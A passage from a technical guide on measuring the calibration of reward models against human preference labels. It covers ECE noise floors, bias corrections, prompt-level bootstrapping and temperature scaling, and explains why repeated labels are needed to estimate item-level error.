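Each row becomes a point on the reliability diagram, with its count and an interval. The usual 95% interval is the observed share s plus or minus 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n_m), where n_m is the number of comparisons in the bin. In the last row, the interval runs from 0.73 to 0.85, which excludes the predicted 0.89. The fourth row's interval also excludes its prediction, but the first three include theirs. A single point outside its interval would be weak evidence of miscalibration, because with ten bins a perfectly calibrated model has a 40% chance of at least one such point.

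The ECE is the average of the absolute gaps, (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.10)/5 = 0.058.

The average signed gap is the model's average confidence minus its accuracy, 0.694 − 0.644 = 0.050, so the model is overconfident overall. This estimate needs no bins, and sampling noise doesn't bias it. Its standard error is about 0.014, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.050. It can't replace the ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

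### Why one label per comparison is enough for the diagram

The diagram can compare predictions with agreement rates because the labels in a bin average out. Suppose a bin held just three comparisons, with agreement rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each label is 1 with a probability equal to its comparison's rate, so the expected number of 1s is 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.1, and the expected share is 0.70. That is also the average of the three rates. The same holds for any number of comparisons with any mixture of rates:

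expected share of 1s in a bin = average agreement rate in the bin

The share is an unbiased estimate of the average rate. More labels per comparison would make the estimate less noisy but wouldn't change its expected value.

This argument holds only if the annotator of each comparison is a random draw from the pool and nobody has filtered the test set by its labels. Real datasets can break both conditions. If the project sent all medical questions to nurses, the labels on those questions estimate the rate among nurses, not the rate in the whole pool. If a dataset keeps only comparisons where a second annotator agreed with the first, its labels match the majority choice more often than the pool's labels would, and a well-calibrated model will look underconfident on it.

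### The noise floor

The ECE can be biased even when the observed share in each bin is unbiased. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the observed share in a bin will still be a little above or below the prediction by chance. Because the ECE uses absolute gaps, these differences add up instead of canceling out. The *noise floor* is the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model.

Its size follows from the variance of a label. A label that is 1 with probability q has variance q(1 − q), and the average of n_m such labels has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n_m). For a rate of 0.65 and 100 labels, this is √(0.2275/100) = 0.048. The gap between share and prediction is then roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.048. The average absolute value of such a draw is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. That makes 0.038. Every bin is expected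 to contribute a gap of this size, so the weighted average over the bins is also 0.038. For n comparisons in M equal-count bins,

noise floor ≈ 0.80 × √(q(1 − q) × M / n)

| Comparisons | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

These figures are for rates near 0.65. With ten times as much data, the noise floor falls only by a factor of about three. Lowering it to 0.01 with ten bins takes about 14,500 comparisons.

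People's disagreement makes the floor higher than evaluators from other fields may expect. The variance of a label, q(1 − q), is greatest at q = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as people approach unanimity. With 100 labels per bin, the floor is 0.040 at a rate of 0.5, 0.032 at 0.8 and 0.017 at 0.95. The same number of labels therefore gives a much less noisy ECE for an image classifier that is right 95% of the time than for a reward model. For the same reason, two reward models can have different floors on the same test set. The one with more extreme predictions has the lower floor, so it could get a slightly lower ECE without being better calibrated.

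It would be convenient to subtract the floor from the observed ECE, but that overcorrects. Noise matters most when there is no true gap for it to add to or subtract from. If the true gap is large, noise raises it about as often as it lowers it, and the absolute value no longer matters. With 100 labels per bin and the same true gap in every bin:

| True gap | Expected ECE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.038 |
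| 0.02 | 0.041 |
| 0.05 | 0.057 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 |

An evaluator who subtracts 0.038 from the measured 0.057 would report 0.019, but the true error is 0.05. The first two rows also show that, on 1,000 comparisons, a model with an error of two percentage points is almost indistinguishable from a perfectly calibrated one. Roelofs and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

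### Simulate the floor

The formula assumes equal-count bins and similar rates in all of them. Simulation needs neither assumption and takes hardly any more work:

1. Keep the model's predictions for the test set and throw the real labels away.
2. Draw a new label for each comparison, 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. By construction, the model is perfectly calibrated to these labels.
3. Compute the ECE with the same code and the same bins as before.
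4. Repeat 1,000 times. The average is the noise floor, and the share of simulated values at or above the real ECE measures how easily chance could have produced it.

Under the normal approximation, the floor for the invented test set is about 0.025, and a calibrated model would exceed 0.040 one time in twenty. The observed error of 0.058 is clearly above that, so the model is miscalibrated. If the 0.058 had come from 200 comparisons, it would have been close to the floor and would not have been evidence of miscalibration.

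If annotators could call ties and the evaluator counts them as halves, the simulated labels need ties too, or the simulation will overstate the noise. If each annotator ranked a list of responses, drawing every pair's label independently is also wrong, because a response that happens to please the annotator tends to win all its comparisons. The evaluator can instead add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each response's reward, sort the responses by the result, and label the higher-ranked response in each pair as the winner. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, and Bradley–Terry uses that distribution's cumulative curve to turn reward gaps into probabilities. Every pair therefore still has the right p, and the labels depend on each other as they would in a real ranking.

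### Corrections and measures without bins

Researchers have looked for estimates that don't have this upward bias. The cleanest correction applies to squared gaps, and meteorologists devised it before machine-learning researchers took it up. In each bin, Kumar and colleagues compute

(average p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n_m − 1)

and average the results over the bins, weighted by size. The subtracted term is an unbiased estimate of how much noise adds to the squared gap. On the invented test set, the root of the average squared gap is 0.066 before the correction and 0.057 after it. These are root-mean-square gaps, which give large gaps extra weight, so an evaluator shouldn't compare them with an ordinary ECE. The corrected value in a single bin can be negative, as it is in the first row of the example. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns that the total can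 also dip slightly below zero.

The ordinary ECE has no such formula because it uses an absolute value, so Kumar and colleagues estimate the bias by simulation. They draw a new share for each bin from a normal distribution centered on the observed share, see how much larger the ECE becomes on average, and subtract that increase from the observed ECE. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster. The correction lowers the invented test set's ECE from 0.058 to 0.054. It helps least when the model is perfectly calibrated, which is when the evaluator needs it most. In that case, the simulated shares contain the original noise plus an equal amount of new noise, so the expected ECE rises by a factor of √2, from 0.038 to 0.054. Subtracting the increase of 0.016 leaves 0.022, still well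 above the true value of zero.

Roelofs and colleagues propose ECE-sweep, a method for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as the observed shares keep rising from one bin to the next. They treat a drop as a sign that the bins have become too small. They found that ECE-sweep worked better for miscalibrated models, while a bias-corrected estimate worked better for perfectly calibrated ones. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which kind of model they have, so I would not rely on either method alone.

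Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid the floor altogether. They ask how well someone could correct the predictions, and test the answer on comparisons that played no part in working out the correction. For preference data, the steps are:

1. Divide the prompts into five parts and set one aside.
2. On the other four, fit a *recalibrator*, a function that turns the model's prediction into a better one.
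3. In the part set aside, record Y − p for a comparison if the recalibrator moves its prediction up, and p − Y if it moves it down.
4. Give each part its turn and average all the records.

Suppose the model predicts 0.70 where people choose A 62% of the time. If the recalibrator correctly moves the prediction down, the records average 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08, the true gap. If it mistakenly moves the prediction up, they average −0.08. If the model is calibrated, they average zero whichever way the recalibrator moves the prediction. A poor recalibrator can therefore only lower the expected result, so the method tends to understate the error, whereas the ordinary ECE overstates it.

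Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 classifiers of tabular data, using artificial labels drawn from known rates. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the true error in 69% to 98% of trials. The cross-validated ones overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error. Plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as V-ECE, while equal-width bins did significantly worse. None of the classifiers was a reward model, and half of them had a true error below about 0.012. For evaluating reward models, equal-count ECE reported next to its simulated floor is a reasonable default, and V-ECE is a good second check when the ECE is close to the floor.

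Some researchers test for calibration directly instead of estimating the error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that tests based on the uncorrected ECE reject well-calibrated models too often. *T-Cal* (2022) develops a formal test, and its experiments on image classifiers show no clear relation between the size of the bias-corrected squared error and whether a test rejects calibration, so a small corrected error can reflect real miscalibration while a larger one is due to noise.

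The evaluator should report a Brier score or log loss alongside whichever measure they pick. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) report a ten-bin ECE and a Brier score for reward models in a simulated walking task. Their method had the lowest ECE but the second-lowest Brier score.

### Resample prompts, not rows

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary from one test set to another. The evaluator draws rows at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recomputes the result and repeats the process many times. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 resamples for their 90% intervals. The method assumes that rows are independent, but in preference data they often aren't.

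Mirrored rows are the simplest case. Mirroring turns a file of 1,000 comparisons into 2,000 rows but adds no new information, so treating the rows as independent makes the standard errors too small by a factor of √2. If each copy also gets its own random label in the simulation, the simulated floor has the right average but too little spread. In the invented test set, the one-in-twenty threshold falls from 0.040 to about 0.035, so an ECE of 0.038 would wrongly count as evidence of miscalibration. The mistake is easy to spot because the reported sample size is twice the number of labels and the diagram looks the same after a half turn around its center, a symmetry that *RewardUQ* also describes. Resampling or simulating before mirroring avoids the problem.

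Several comparisons from one prompt are harder to notice. They may share a response or an annotator, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 comparisons come from 250 prompts with four comparisons each, the four always land in the same bin, and the errors Y − p within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of each bin's share then grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The 1,000 comparisons give about as much precision as 530 independent ones, and the floor rises from 0.038 to 0.052. On the diagram, the points scatter around the diagonal more widely than expected from their intervals, with no consistent pattern.

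To allow for this, the evaluator resamples prompts instead of rows and includes all the comparisons for each prompt drawn. If the interval is much wider than the one from resampling single rows, the dependence matters. If a handful of annotators labelled most of the file, the evaluator should also try resampling annotators, since one person's habits may affect hundreds of labels.

Bootstrap intervals for the ECE sit too high because each resample adds noise to the noise already in the data. The resampled values practically never reach zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model, so an interval from 0.04 to 0.07 doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. Comparing the measured ECE with the simulated floor is a better test. The bootstrap is more useful for signed gaps, or for the difference in log loss between two models on the same resampled prompts.

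### Fit a temperature on other prompts

If the model turns out to be overconfident across the board, temperature scaling is the simplest repair. For a reward model, the adjusted probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/T))

and the evaluator searches for the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the recalibration prompts. Single labels are enough for this. It is the same as logistic regression with the reward gap as the only input, no constant term, and a slope of 1/T. The constant has to stay out, because otherwise swapping the two responses would no longer turn p into 1 − p. The order of A and B makes no difference to the fit, so here a file with the chosen response first does no harm.

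On the invented test set, the best temperature is about 1.55, which lowers a confidence of 0.89 to 0.79. With 1,000 labels, anything from about 1.3 to 1.9 would be plausible. One temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about style and underconfident about mathematics, because the fitted value would be a compromise between the two.

Fitting the temperature on the test set makes the result look better than it is. In the example, the ECE drops from 0.058 to 0.013 when the evaluator measures it on the same comparisons used to fit the temperature. That is about half the noise floor, so even a perfectly calibrated model would usually have a higher ECE on fresh comparisons. Part of this low value is luck, and a single parameter can't overfit 1,000 labels by much. The larger problem is that the temperature corrects the average overconfidence on these prompts, and the model may need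 a different correction on others.

When a repair is fitted and measured on the same comparisons, the ECE comes out too low, and more flexible repairs lower it further. If the evaluator replaces each prediction with the observed share in its bin, then measures on the same comparisons with the same bins, the ECE is exactly zero, however bad the model was. An ECE far below the simulated floor is therefore a reason to ask which comparisons the evaluator used for the repair.

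## What single labels leave undetermined about individual comparisons

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that p is close to q in any individual comparison, as the example of the model that always predicts 0.50 shows. With one label per comparison, we can't tell from p and Y alone how close p is to q.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose a reward model gives its favored response, A, a probability of 0.7 in every comparison of a large test set. In world 1, half the comparisons have an agreement rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. In world 2, every comparison has an agreement rate of 0.7.

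Suppose one random annotator labels a randomly chosen comparison. The label is A with probability 0.7 in world 2 and with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 in world 1. The same holds for every other comparison in the file, so the predictions and labels have the same distribution in both worlds, and an evaluator cannot distinguish the worlds using only p and Y. As the file grows, the ECE tends to 0 and the Brier score tends to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 in both worlds.

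Yet the model's predictions are all exactly right in world 2 and all off by 0.2 in world 1. Its reward gaps are also wrong in world 1. The model's gap is 0.85 in every comparison, but the gap that matches people's preferences is 2.2 in half of the comparisons and zero in the rest.

### The Brier score adds two things together

The Brier score is the same in both worlds because it is a sum, and the two worlds divide the sum differently. In a single comparison, the error against the label has two parts:

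p − Y = (p − q) + (q − Y)

Squaring both sides gives

(p − Y)² = (p − q)² + 2(p − q)(q − Y) + (q − Y)²

Next, average over all the annotators who might have supplied the label. Only Y varies, and its average is q, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term becomes the variance of the label, q(1 − q). Averaging over comparisons then gives

E(p − Y)² = E(p − q)² + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term on the right is the item-level error. The second measures how much people disagree: it is zero where everyone would choose the same response and 0.25 where they split evenly. Single labels give the sum but not its parts. It helps to add a third world, in which everyone agrees in every comparison, on A in 70% of them and on B in 30%:

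| | Brier score | Item-level error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: q is 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| World 2: q is always 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| World 3: q is 1 or 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

A model with a Brier score of 0.21 may be impossible to improve, or it may have missed every difference between the comparisons.

Differences between models are easier to interpret. Two reward models tested on the same comparisons have the same disagreement term in their Brier scores, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. If one model scores 0.21 and another 0.19, then, apart from sampling noise, the second model's item-level error is 0.02 lower, and the first model's must be at least 0.02. The evaluator can't tell from the scores how much error the second model still has.

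### Grouping loss

The calibration literature has a name for the error that the ECE misses. Write c for the average agreement rate among comparisons that receive the same prediction. The item-level error then splits again:

E(p − q)² = E(p − c)² + E(c − q)²

The first term is ordinary miscalibration, with squared gaps instead of the ECE's absolute gaps. The second is the *grouping loss*, the spread of agreement rates among comparisons with the same prediction. It is 0.04 in world 1 and zero in world 2. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits Meelis Kull and Peter Flach with the name, and Murphy and Winkler (1977) with the observation that good calibration within groups can hide such errors.

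In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) developed the first method for estimating part of the grouping loss in ordinary datasets. They also collected passages from well-regarded works that confuse a calibrated score with the true probability. The two can differ even when a model is as accurate as possible. The model in world 1 agrees with 70% of labels, and even someone who knew every q could not predict them more accurately, because half of the comparisons are coin tosses.

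Recalibration doesn't help either. A recalibrator's only input is the prediction, so it has to map every 0.7 to the same value, and in world 1 the best value is still 0.7. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a starker example, in which the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and a model always predicts 0.5. Grouping loss makes up 0.16 of that model's Brier score of 0.25. To reduce the grouping loss, a developer has to change the model so that its predictions depend on something in the text that doesn't currently affect them.

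### More comparisons do not settle it

Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that, without added assumptions, more single labels can't narrow the estimate of an individual comparison's q beyond a certain limit. Suppose the evaluator wants an interval that contains the q of a new comparison 90% of the time, whatever the pattern of agreement rates. Such an interval must also contain the new label, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. In world 2, the paper's formula gives an average interval length of at least 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many labels the evaluator collects.

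The reason is in the third row of the table. Labels from world 2 look just like labels from world 3, where every q is 0 or 1, so a method that has to work in both must allow for either. The proof requires that no comparison appears twice. A second label on the same comparisons would distinguish world 1 from world 2, because pairs of annotators agree more often in world 1.

Even if we knew that q was 0.7, we couldn't tell what share of careful annotators prefer A. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) models a careless annotator as someone who flips a coin. If 90% of careful annotators prefer A but half of the pool is careless, the label is A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The probability is the same if every annotator is careful and 70% of them prefer A.

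### An early test with known probabilities

The difference between calibration on groups of comparisons and calibration on individual ones came up early in research on language reward models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained models on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence and found that the confidence in each bin was close to the rate at which the predictions matched the human labels. The match improved with larger models and more training data.

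They also wanted to know whether a reward model's uncertainty estimates could identify its wrong predictions. This required comparisons with a known q, which they couldn't get from the human labels. So they trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the true values of q, and drew artificial labels from them. They then used part of the data, with these labels, to train an *ensemble* of several reward models, each with different random starting values in its last layer and a different sample of the data. They used the variance of the models' predictions to estimate the ensemble's uncertainty.

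For each comparison, Gleave and Irving measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the known probability, then checked whether comparisons with larger errors also had more variance. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. In a separate experiment with the human labels, choosing training comparisons by their variance worked no better than choosing them at random.

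The 0.36 figure is a poor guide to current reward models. The largest model in the study had only 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the only task was summarisation. All the ensemble members started from the same pretrained model, and Gleave and Irving suspect that this made them too similar to disagree usefully. The artificial labeller's probabilities may not resemble real agreement rates either. Still, the reliability diagram was close to the diagonal and did not show how hard the errors would be to locate.

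### Split the comparisons by what you can observe

Single labels can show that item-level error exists if the evaluator uses information beyond p and Y. Suppose the comparisons with q = 0.9 in world 1 are about programming and those with q = 0.5 are about poetry. Splitting the file by topic shows that annotators chose the favored response 90% of the time for programming and 50% for poetry. The model predicted 0.7 for both, so its item-level error is at least 0.2² = 0.04.

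Few features match agreement that closely. The evaluator might instead split the file by whether the favored response is the longer one. If the 0.9 comparisons make up three quarters of one group and one quarter of the other, the shares are 0.80 and 0.60. Each is 0.1 from the prediction, so the split reveals a squared error of 0.01, a quarter of the true value. A feature unrelated to agreement gives 0.70 in both groups, as every split does in world 2.

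The general rule is that the average of the squared errors in a group can't be smaller than the square of the average error:

E(p − q)² ≥ Σ (n_g / n) × (average q in group g − average p in group g)²

Here n_g is the number of comparisons in group g, and the share of A labels in the group estimates its average q. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the matching result for the grouping loss, that a split captures the differences between groups but misses any spread within them. Better groups raise the lower bound, but no split by topic or length can give a useful upper bound. The only upper bound is the Brier score, which the error would equal if everyone agreed in every comparison, as in world 3.

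In practice, the evaluator should split by prediction as well as by feature, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel within a topic.

Noise in small groups can look like error. With 20 groups of ten labels each, the right-hand side averages 0.021 in world 2, where the true error is zero. The noise correction that Kumar and colleagues apply to bins also works for these groups. With 100 labels in each of the two length groups, the correction lowers the estimate from 0.010 to 0.008. Searching for the features with the biggest gaps also finds gaps that are due to chance. To avoid this, Perez-Lebel and colleagues let a decision tree choose the groups using one part of the labels and measured the gaps on the rest.

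They tested 15 image classifiers and found substantial grouping loss in most of them on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions, but little or none on ordinary photographs. After recalibration, one network was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident about some of the unusual images and underconfident about others. A text classifier showed the same problem on topics missing from its training data, but not on familiar ones. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports substantial grouping loss in language models' confidence, both in groups the researchers defined, for instance by popularity, and in groups an algorithm found. None of these experiments used reward models, but the results suggest checking reward models first on prompts unlike their training data.

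Splitting the labels by annotator can give an upper bound on the item-level error if the project assigned comparisons at random. Each annotator then saw the same mixture of comparisons, so a difference between annotators comes from the people. Suppose half of them choose the favored response 80% of the time and the other half 60%. The two halves must differ on at least 20% of comparisons, so the disagreement term is at least 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the item-level error is at most 0.21 − 0.05 = 0.16. This bound is far too loose to separate world 1 from world 2. If the project instead gave poetry to some annotators and programming to others, the difference may come from the topics, and the bound doesn't hold.

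### Preference-strength ratings

Many projects ask annotators how much better the chosen response is. One person's answer is not necessarily an estimate of q, since "slightly better" need not imply a narrow majority, or "much better" a wide one.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives each rating a number, such as 1 for "A is better", 0.75 for "A is slightly better" and 0.5 for "the same". It assumes that in every comparison, the average rating across the population equals the share of people who prefer A. The paper proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that response.

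If the assumption holds, the Brier derivation works with a rating in place of Y, so the average squared distance between predictions and ratings is an upper limit on the item-level error. For example, if the model predicts 0.7 everywhere, 80% of ratings are 0.75, and 20% are 0.5, the limit is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.01, which rules out world 1.

But how strongly one person prefers a response is different from how many people prefer it. If two responses are identical except that B has a typo, everyone may call A slightly better. The average rating is then 0.75, while q, the share of people who prefer A, is 1. For a model that predicts 0.7, the supposed upper limit on squared error would be 0.0025, but the true squared error is 0.09. People can also have strong preferences that conflict. Zhang and colleagues found annotators who significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref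 comparisons and 15% of those in HelpSteer2. A single "much better" rating from such a comparison doesn't reveal the disagreement. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats the same ratings as the size of the difference in reward, without equating them with a share of the population.

Ratings do carry some information about agreement. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3, which has several annotators per comparison. They set aside one annotator's vote, kept the cases where the others all chose the same response, and checked whether the held-out vote matched. It matched 96.35% of the time when the others' average strength was at most 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 3, and all 3,929 times when their average was higher. They warn that this doesn't make the ratings calibrated probabilities. The perfect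 agreement is also hard to reconcile with the strong opposite preferences in HelpSteer2. Filtering is one possible explanation, since the published HelpSteer2 leaves out comparisons with high disagreement.

A single person's ratings can also be unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases they had first rated "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly better" (58.6%). Stronger preferences were more stable, as expected, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" comparisons, which would distort a test of calibration.

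People also use the scale differently, so *ResponseRank* compares strength signals only within groups where they should mean the same thing, such as one annotator's answers. This ranks comparisons by preference strength but doesn't estimate the share of the pool that prefers a given response. Its language experiments used agreement between annotators as the strength signal, which requires several labels per comparison.

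### Calibrating each annotator

If annotators use rating scales differently, an evaluator might try to correct for each person's habits. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) does this for people who rate responses from 0 to 100. It estimates an *offset* for each person, which is higher for generous raters, and a *slope*, which is higher for people whose ratings change more with reward. These estimates are unreliable when a person has given few ratings, so the method pulls them towards the population average, noisier ones more strongly.

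Raj tested the method on 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people in 75 countries. The typical error in predicting a person's rating fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.58%). The method started to help at about five ratings per person. With around three, it did worse than a single formula for everyone.

To use an offset and slope for each person as a substitute for repeated labels, an evaluator would have to assume that people share one underlying reward and differ only in how they turn it into ratings. When the ratings become a choice between two responses, the offset cancels because it raises both ratings equally. Yet on PRISM, offsets alone gave a 7.46% improvement, against 0.74% for slopes alone. The slope affects the choice probability by scaling the reward gap. If the gap is 0.85 in favor of response A, a slope of 2 gives a 0.85 probability of choosing A, and a slope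 of 0.5 gives 0.60. The adjustment would predict that both people lean towards A even if their tastes were opposite. Positive slopes can't change which response is predicted to win, so accuracy on pairs was 0.6834 with and without the adjustment.

In world 1, every comparison has the same reward gap, so each person's adjusted probability is the same in every comparison, and the method can't separate comparisons where nearly everyone prefers A from those where people split evenly. It did lower average log loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%, with most of the gain coming from a minority of unusual raters, so it may be a useful correction for known annotators. On MultiPref, where people choose between ordered categories instead of giving a score, its error fell by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted nearly 18%. Raj attributes the shortfall to the method's assumption that differences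 between people are normally distributed.

### AI judges in place of people

A language model can judge the same comparison a hundred times for almost no money. Those answers can replace repeated human labels only if the share that favors A equals the share of the annotator pool that prefers A, and there is no general reason to expect that. Repeated answers from one model differ because the software picks words at random, and a developer can change the amount of randomness without changing anyone's preferences. Giving the model different personas adds variety, but the evaluator then has to assume that the personas disagree as often as real people do.

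The evidence so far suggests that language models predict human disagreement poorly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the spread of a judge's probabilities with the spread of human judgments. On 961 items from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the correlation was weak in most settings and absent in one. On 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, it was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) finds that language models do not capture the uncertainty in judgments of emotion, and cites earlier work in which they struggled to predict human disagreement on several tasks.

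Judges also do worst where agreement is low. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) uses five human labels per item and finds that a judge's success at matching the most common label depends heavily on how many people chose it. Part of this is unavoidable, since a label that won 3–2 could easily have lost with five other people. But these comparisons are also where an evaluator most needs to know q. A judge's answers can also consistently match the preferences of one part of the pool, and then querying it more often only repeats those preferences.

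*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a formal way to justify replacing human annotators with a judge. It leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the judge or that annotator better matches the others. A judge can do well on such a test and still be useless for estimating q. If 70% of people prefer A, a judge that always answers A matches a random annotator 70% of the time, while a second person does so only 58% of the time. But that judge's hundred answers would put the agreement rate at 100%. The test also requires comparisons that several people have labelled.

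## Collect repeated labels: how many annotators on how many comparisons

If a second person labels the same comparisons, the evaluator can estimate how far predictions are from agreement rates. Two labels per comparison are enough to estimate the average item-level error, but far too few to estimate q for any one comparison.

### What a second label adds

Suppose two people, drawn independently from the annotator pool, label the same comparison. Call their labels Y₁ and Y₂. Each label has an average value of q, so p − Y₁ and p − Y₂ both average p − q. Because the labels are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

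E[(p − Y₁)(p − Y₂)] = (p − q)²

The mean of (p − Y₁)(p − Y₂) over all doubly labelled comparisons is an unbiased estimate of the item-level error, E(p − q)². With only one label, the evaluator has to square p − Y₁, which adds the label's variance to the estimate.

We can also use the two labels to measure disagreement. They differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so we can estimate E[q(1 − q)] by halving the share of comparisons on which the annotators disagree. These are the two parts of the Brier score that we could not separate with single labels. In any sample, their estimates add up exactly to the average Brier score over both sets of labels.

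In the two worlds from the previous section, the model always predicts 0.7, while q is 0.9 or 0.5 in world 1 and always 0.7 in world 2. Two labels per comparison give:

| | Product | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators choose A | 0.09 | 53% | 49% |
| They differ | −0.21 | 34% | 42% |
| Both choose B | 0.49 | 13% | 9% |
| Average product | | 0.04 | 0 |
| Pairwise agreement | | 0.66 | 0.58 |

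*Pairwise agreement* is the probability that two annotators from the same pool give the same label. The average products are the true item-level errors. With 1,000 doubly labelled comparisons, estimates of these products have a standard error of about 0.007 in either world, so an estimate of 0.04 is almost six standard errors from zero.

Some products are negative, and the average can also be negative by chance when the true error is small. The evaluator should report a negative average as it is, since rounding it up to zero would bias the estimate. Mirroring is unnecessary here because swapping A and B doesn't change the product.

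Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain the same idea with X-rays in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Two doctors would disagree on half of the completely ambiguous scans but on none of the clear ones. They note that the method can't work for health outcomes, which happen only once per patient. It can work for preferences, because a developer can always ask another annotator.

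Repeated labels can also show where agreement rates vary most among comparisons with similar predictions. In a bin of similar predictions, the share of comparisons where both annotators choose A estimates the average of q². Subtracting the square of the average rate gives the variance of the agreement rates, which is the grouping loss. This is 0.53 − 0.7² = 0.04 in world 1 and 0.49 − 0.7² = 0 in world 2.

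In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) replace the bins with smooth curves. They add a little random noise to the model's outputs, then fit one curve to Y₁ and another to Y₁Y₂. They prove that the error of the calibration estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of doubly labelled items, and that no method can do much better in this setting. The curves can also repair each prediction by giving it a corrected average and variance. For world 1, the repaired output would be "0.7, with a variance of 0.04" for every comparison. A developer would learn that the comparisons differ, but not which ones are close to unanimous.

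### Vote shares need a correction

If you average several labels per comparison into a vote share s, the mean of (p − s)² overstates the item-level error. Halpern and colleagues prove that even a perfect predictor gets a positive score, equal to the sampling variance of the vote share. With k labels per comparison, that excess is E[q(1 − q)]/k. In world 2, where the true error is zero, it is 0.105 with two labels, 0.042 with five and 0.021 with ten.

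The excess is the same for every model tested on the same comparisons, so it doesn't change which model has the lower expected score. To estimate the size of the error, the evaluator can subtract s(1 − s)/(k − 1) from each comparison's squared distance before averaging, which is the correction Kumar and colleagues apply to bins. With two labels, the corrected value for each comparison is again (p − Y₁)(p − Y₂), and with more labels it is the average of that product over all pairs of annotators.

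The spread of the vote shares is also misleading. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which tests calibration methods on data with known probabilities, gives the example of a bin where every rate is exactly 0.5. With two labels per comparison, the vote shares are 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so half of the comparisons would look unanimous.

### Spending a fixed number of labels

Suppose the evaluator can afford L labels and puts k of them on each comparison, which leaves L/k comparisons. For one bin of the reliability diagram, the variance of the observed share is

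(k × Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]) / L

where Var(q) is the variance of the agreement rates in the bin. The share varies because of which comparisons happened to enter the test set and because of who happened to label them. The second source depends only on the total number of labels. The first grows with k, because more labels per comparison means fewer comparisons. One label per comparison is therefore the best choice for the diagram, and other values of k only match it if all the agreement rates in the bin are equal.

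Measuring item-level error requires at least two labels per comparison. The best number of labels per comparison depends on the data, as the standard errors for a budget of 2,000 labels show. In world 3, everyone prefers A in 70% of comparisons, and everyone prefers B in the rest.

| Labels per comparison | Comparisons | Share choosing A, world 1 | Item-level error, world 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
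| 1 | 2,000 | 0.010 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 667 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

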